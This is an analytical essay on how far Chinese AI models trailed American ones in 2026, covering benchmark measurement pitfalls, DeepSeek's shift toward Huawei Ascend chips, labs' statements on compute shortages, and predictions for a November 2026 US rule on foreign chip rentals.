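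These lags show no clear trend. Z.ai released GLM-5.1 two weeks before Moonshot released Kimi K2.6, yet the two models' lags differ by three months. The 2026 lags are all longer than Epoch AI's average of four months, so the estimated lag depends heavily on how one converts scores into time.

The scores are uncertain too. Epoch AI's interval for Kimi K2.6 runs from 148.4 to 159.3. At the bottom of that range, the model was more than eight months behind, and at the top it was level with the best American model of that week. Some of this error probably affects all models alike, so the lag is less uncertain than the range suggests.

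The longest estimate of V4-Pro's lag behind American models comes from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* reports that CAISI tested the model on cybersecurity, software development, mathematics, natural science and abstract reasoning. DeepSeek had presented V4-Pro as roughly equal to GPT-5.4 and Anthropic's Opus 4.6. CAISI found it closer to GPT-5, which was then eight months old, though it nearly matched the best American models in mathematics.

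CAISI also concluded that the gap between the two countries was widening. The Decoder points out that CAISI probably has a political agenda, and that an index from the independent firm Artificial Analysis showed a fairly constant gap.

The UK's AI Security Institute found the opposite trend. Its estimate of a four-to-seven-month gap appears to cover only cybersecurity tasks, although NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before* describes it as a general measure of capability. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the best open model, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, six to seven months behind in cybersecurity.

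DeepSeek's own estimate of a three-to-six-month gap is at the low end. ChinaTalk's writers, in their article on *DeepSeek-V4*, thought the model felt further behind. Still, DeepSeek admits in its own report that it is behind, so the estimate is not just advertising.

### How the choice of test changes the lag

Håvard Tveit Ihle, a researcher at the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment, found Chinese models four to six months behind on public tests and eight to ten months behind on private ones, according to Hindustan Times' *China is having another AI moment*. Developers can train a model on public test questions or close imitations of them, which they can't easily do with private tests. Ihle thinks Chinese laboratories may be teaching to the test without realizing it.

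*How far behind are open models*, an analysis from the team that runs the private benchmark WeirdML, also concludes that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. It is probably the same study, so the two accounts shouldn't count as independent evidence. The analysis found much the same trend over time on public and private tests, so public scores may be a fair guide to whether the lag is growing, even if they are a poor guide to its length.

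The same analysis warns that private tests may instead inflate the gap. To protect their questions, testers often run open models through outside companies that promise not to store the data. If those companies run a model badly, it scores lower than it should.

Epoch AI tests models with questions about photographs of half-assembled IKEA furniture, a task that laboratories are very unlikely to tune their models for. Open models were about seven months behind on this test, which is closer to the lags Ihle found on private tests than to those he found on public ones. The gap may partly reflect a weakness in reading images.

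Differences in test scores also shrink once the leading models can answer most of the questions. Suppose the chance of a correct answer follows the usual S-shaped curve, 1/(1 + e^(−x)), where x is the model's ability minus the question's difficulty. An advantage of one unit in ability raises a score from 50 to 73 percent in the middle of the curve, but only from 95 to 98 percent near the top. If ability grows steadily, both gaps take the same time to close.

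Small differences in scores have nonetheless produced confident headlines. Business Today's *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero, Stanford report shows* (2026) quotes the finding in Stanford University's AI Index that the gap had "effectively closed," with Anthropic's best model leading by 2.7 percent in March 2026. The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026) reported that Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap at 3 percent in October, based on the LiveBench test, where DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash scored 81.1 and the best Anthropic model 83.4. Only three of the top 15 models were Chinese.

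Less than two months later, the best Chinese model on Artificial Analysis's index scored 47 and the best American one 65, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat*. That is a gap of 28 percent. The difference from the LiveBench result reflects harder tests added by Artificial Analysis, stronger American models and differences in what the two benchmarks measure, rather than a collapse in Chinese models' performance.

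The date of a measurement also matters, because companies release models at intervals. The blogger scaling01 explains in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier* that a follower's score usually falls between those of two frontier models. Counting from the release of the higher-scoring model understates the lag, and counting from the release of the lower-scoring one overstates it. For Kimi K2.6, the two methods give lags of five months and more than eight months.

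A follower's lag is also usually shortest on the day it releases a model. In July 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K3 ranked third in the world on Artificial Analysis's index. By mid-September it had fallen to ninth (The Korea Times, *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US*, 2026).

Measuring the lag only at scores Chinese models have matched can hide a slowdown. In *How far behind is open-source AI*, yaroslavvb (2026) calculated that GLM-5.2 was 3.4 months behind in June 2026, because it matched GPT-5.4's score of 51. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 already had a score of 60, and the lag at that level could not be measured until a Chinese model reached it. If Chinese laboratories stopped releasing models, this method would produce no new lags and the average would stay low. A fair test has to count the time since American models reached scores no Chinese model has matched.

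### V4 and the move to Huawei's chips

DeepSeek took 16 months to get from V3 to V4, and kept improving its older models in the meantime. On the December 2025 edition of Epoch AI's index, its reasoning models gained 5.3 points between R1 in January 2025 and V3.2 in December, with roughly the same base model and hardly any more training compute. Over the same period OpenAI gained 11 points between o3-mini and GPT-5.2, about twice as much.

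In a report that ChinaTalk translated in its article on *DeepSeek-V4*, 36Kr attributes V4's delay to changes in decision-making at DeepSeek and to moving its training software from Nvidia chips to Huawei's Ascend chips. An insider connected the failed training run of mid-2025 to the chip switch, but 36Kr doesn't say that the run itself was on Ascend. ChinaTalk thinks the effort to use domestic chips probably caused the failure and set DeepSeek back by months.

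Moving a model to new chips takes a lot of engineering. Most AI software depends on Nvidia's programming system, CUDA, which does not work on Ascend chips. DeepSeek wrote much of V4's low-level code in TileLang, a language that engineers can translate for several kinds of chip. It also adopted a 4-bit number format that is not tied to Nvidia.

In this case, labor replaced compute in an unusual sense. The engineers were making a second-rate chip usable, which adds to the supply of compute, rather than finding better algorithms with fewer experiments. In the CES function, their work raises compute (K), even though they are on the payroll as labor (L). Counting them as research labor would overstate how many people DeepSeek put into research.

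Politics as well as scarcity motivated this work. According to ChinaTalk, people expected DeepSeek, more than any other laboratory, to prove that Chinese chips were good enough, while its competitors used smuggled chips or rented Nvidia chips abroad. If DeepSeek could also have rented Nvidia chips, some of the delay was due to politics rather than scarcity.

ChinaTalk concluded that DeepSeek had still trained V4 on Nvidia chips, and traces in the model's weights later suggested that they were Blackwells. Claims about Huawei's Ascend chips are easy to misread because training, post-training and serving have very different hardware requirements.

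Serving is the easiest of these, since a few chips can run a copy of the model independently of the rest. Huawei said in April 2026 that its Ascend systems could run V4. DeepSeek said that a shortage of high-end compute limited how many V4-Pro users it could serve, and that it expected to cut the price sharply once Huawei shipped its Ascend 950 systems in volume later that year.

Post-training is the stage that turns a base model into an assistant or a reasoning model. James (2026) reported in *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model* that, according to the Shenzhen government, a cluster of about 1,000 Ascend 910C chips had post-trained V4-Pro and updated all of its parameters. Updating all 1.6 trillion parameters is harder than adjusting a small add-on because the chips have to store and synchronize far more data. However, the claim comes from a government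 promoting a local company, and the team was Huawei's rather than DeepSeek's. Post-training can also take relatively little compute. R1's took about 5 percent as many chip-hours as V3's training.

Pretraining a large model is the hardest test because thousands of chips have to work together for weeks. DeepSeek and Huawei were preparing for pretraining by September 2026, when DeepSeek described joint work on a unit of 128 linked Ascend 950 chips. V3's cluster had 16 times as many chips. Expansión's *DeepSeek y Huawei se alían para reducir la dependencia de Nvidia* (2026) ("DeepSeek and Huawei join forces to reduce dependence on Nvidia") reports that the engineers tuned the calculations and the communication between chips.

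Reports about DeepSeek's next model, V5, disagree on how far along it is. TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans to train V5 model on Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) cites a November 3 Chinese newspaper report that DeepSeek plans to train the model on Ascend. Li (2026), in *DeepSeek V5 reportedly targets Huawei Ascend 950 training in 2027*, expects full training on Ascend in 2027. Later in November, the Wall Street Journal (carried by Hindustan Times) wrote that DeepSeek had already been training V5 on Ascend chips. These accounts could all be true if DeepSeek was doing smaller runs first. All of them depend on unnamed sources, and DeepSeek did not respond to the Journal's questions.

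| Stage | What reports describe | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining V4 | Nvidia chips | Outside analysis, including traces in the weights |
| Post-training V4-Pro | About 1,000 Ascend 910C chips, by a Huawei-led team | Claim by the Shenzhen government |
| Serving V4 | Ascend systems can run it | Claim by Huawei |
| Training V5 | Ascend chips, planned or already under way | Unnamed sources |

A successful V5 would be the best evidence so far that engineers can make up for weaker chips, but it would not mean that DeepSeek had enough chips. Huawei planned to make about 750,000 of its newest chips in 2026, which ChinaTalk equates with one week of American production after adjusting for quality. Buyers such as DeepSeek face waits of more than a year for the latest Chinese chips, according to The Straits Times' *Jensen Huang is back*.

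### What the laboratories say about compute

In 2024, before V3 made DeepSeek famous, Liang Wenfeng said the company's problem was the chip embargo, not funding. By April 2026 money had become a problem too. Insiders told 36Kr that DeepSeek was opening to investors because it needed funds for larger models and for keeping its staff. They also said it had postponed training an image-generation model because it was short of computing power and cash.

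Tang Jie, who leads Z.ai, has sounded both pessimistic and confident. In early April 2026, Epoch AI quoted a recent remark of his that the gap between American and Chinese AI may be "actually widening." In June, after Z.ai released GLM-5.2, Elon Musk predicted that a Chinese company would match Anthropic's Fable by early 2027. Tang replied that it "won't take that long," according to Mint's *America’s new chip controls will hit China’s AI industry hard*.

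The two statements contradict each other less than they seem to. Fable 5 was new in June, so a Chinese model that matched it in early 2027 would be more than half a year behind. Tang was promising a somewhat shorter lag, about the same as Chinese laboratories had already achieved. He also had a new product to sell in June, and the earlier remark is more credible because it did not help his company.

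The large technology companies issued warnings soon after the US government announced its November 2026 rule. On November 18, Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said that reduced access to advanced compute could make a future Hunyuan model take longer to develop. "It sets everyone back in China," he told analysts. The next day, Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said the company might scale back its long-term target for expanding data centers. Mint reports that he also expected Alibaba's compute shortage to worsen over the next two years and said the company would increasingly train its Qwen models on chips from its subsidiary T-Head.

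Executives have reasons to blame a foreign government for delays they might have had anyway. But their warnings are more believable than a complaint to the press would be, because they were telling shareholders bad news about their own products.

The testimony that bears most directly on substitution comes from engineers at DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, who told the Wall Street Journal that research had repeatedly slowed in the past year, partly because of compute shortages. These companies employ some of China's best AI researchers, who evidently could not fully make up for the missing chips. The engineers did not say how large the slowdown was or what else contributed to it, so their account rules out only the strongest claim for labor, that it can fully offset a compute shortage.

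Serving users competes with research for the same chips. Moonshot suspended new subscriptions soon after it released Kimi K3 in July, and in October it apologized for restricting the use of K3.1-Pro. In mid-November, DeepSeek began limiting its chatbot, for example by capping the length of documents it would read, to free compute for training. A company that protects its research this way can keep its models competitive for a while, so the shortage hurts its sales before it affects its benchmark scores.

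### Why the November 2026 rule is a better experiment

The November rule on foreign rentals could cut off compute that laboratories are using now, whereas the earlier bans on chip sales took effect slowly. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* estimates that chips rented abroad provide about a fifth of China's AI compute, but about a third of the compute it can use to train the most advanced models, because the rented chips are in larger clusters.

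The rule also affects some Chinese companies more than others, which provides the comparison group that earlier controls lacked. Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance are believed to have stockpiled Nvidia chips, and they get priority for the best domestic ones. Moonshot and MiniMax have fewer alternatives and may have to rent from their larger competitors. These companies all operate in the same country, hire from the same universities and read the same papers. If those that lose the most compute fall behind the others, the cause is more likely to be compute than any difference between China and the United States.

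Some companies do not fit neatly into these groups. ByteDance has a large stockpile but probably also rents more compute abroad than anyone else. ChinaTalk notes that the largest operator of data centers in Johor, Malaysia, gets 69 percent of its revenue from one company that appears to be ByteDance. If DeepSeek is training V5 on Ascend chips, it may be less exposed than other startups.

The size of the cut determines how much can be learned from the experiment. The table uses the CES function with equal weights and compares each laboratory with what it would have had without the rule.

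| σ | Output after losing a third of compute | Staff needed to offset it | Output after losing two-thirds | Staff needed to offset it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.82 | 1.4 times | 0.62 | 2.0 times |
| 1 | 0.82 | 1.5 times | 0.58 | 3.0 times |
| 0.5 | 0.80 | 2.0 times | 0.50 | no amount |

No benchmark could tell 0.80 from 0.82, so the experiment needs larger losses, and laboratories that respond to them by hiring.

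Losses could be larger because companies planned to rent much more. Before the rule, the Institute for Progress expected the foreign compute available to Chinese companies to grow from the equivalent of one million H100s at the end of 2026 to 2.8 million a year later. A laboratory that depends entirely on foreign rentals and can't expand them would end 2027 with just over a third of the compute it would otherwise have had.

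### Predictions for 2027

If labor replaces compute easily, laboratories that lose access to rented chips should hire more researchers, or move existing ones from products to research, and then recover. Moonshot and MiniMax would stay roughly as far behind the American frontier as Alibaba and Tencent. Any extra lag would come mainly from smaller final training runs.

If labor is a poor substitute for compute, hiring should do little to help the exposed companies. They should fall further behind the protected ones, even when they have good researchers and enough money to pay them. The gap should also keep growing through 2027 and 2028, because a laboratory that runs fewer experiments this year has fewer new methods to use next year.

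A Shanghai investor quoted by Mint fears that researchers will move to where the computing power is. Such departures would not show which hypothesis is correct. Under both, an extra researcher is worth less at a laboratory with fewer chips, so some people would be expected to leave.

The rule may have only a small effect on the overall lag. ChinaTalk measures the rule's effect by how much later Chinese companies reach a given amount of compute. In its model, the rule delays China's frontier compute by a little over a month by the end of 2028 for every ten percentage points of rented compute it actually stops. At that rate, the rule would have to stop about half of the rented compute to cause the six-month delay in the article's title.

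If Chinese compute grows between twofold and fourfold a year, a six-month delay leaves labs with about 50% to 70% of the compute they would otherwise have at any moment. With equally good methods, the smaller training runs would add between one and two and a half months to the capability lag, not the full six. Slower research would add more over time. Estimates of the lag from public and private tests already differ by about four months, so only a comparison that uses the same tests throughout could detect a change of this size.

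Enforcement is the largest unknown and accounts for about half the spread in ChinaTalk's results. The exemption for recommendation systems could become a large loophole for a company like ByteDance. The rule does not currently cover data centers in the United States, so a Chinese company could try renting there. Middlemen might also lease capacity in countries such as Japan or Kazakhstan. If the lag stays the same, labor may have replaced the lost compute, or laboratories may never have lost it.

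Beijing could also end at least part of the shortage itself. It has withheld approval for about 600,000 H200s waiting in Hong Kong, according to a Reuters report cited by The Straits Times. In the longer run, domestic chips may fill the gap. The bank UBS thinks Chinese chipmakers could supply nearly 90 percent of the country's AI processors in 2028, up from 40 percent in 2025. But that share would rise if imports stopped, even if Chinese production did not grow.

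Nothing published by early December 2026 can settle the matter, because existing suppliers have until about mid-February 2027 to obtain licenses and a final training run takes two or three months after that. The first models trained entirely under the rule are therefore unlikely to appear before the middle of 2027. Tom's Hardware cites a single, unconfirmed Reuters report that Z.ai has already pushed back its releases, and forecasts that the Chinese lag could grow to nine months. The tighter defenses against distillation could account for part of a nine-month lag.
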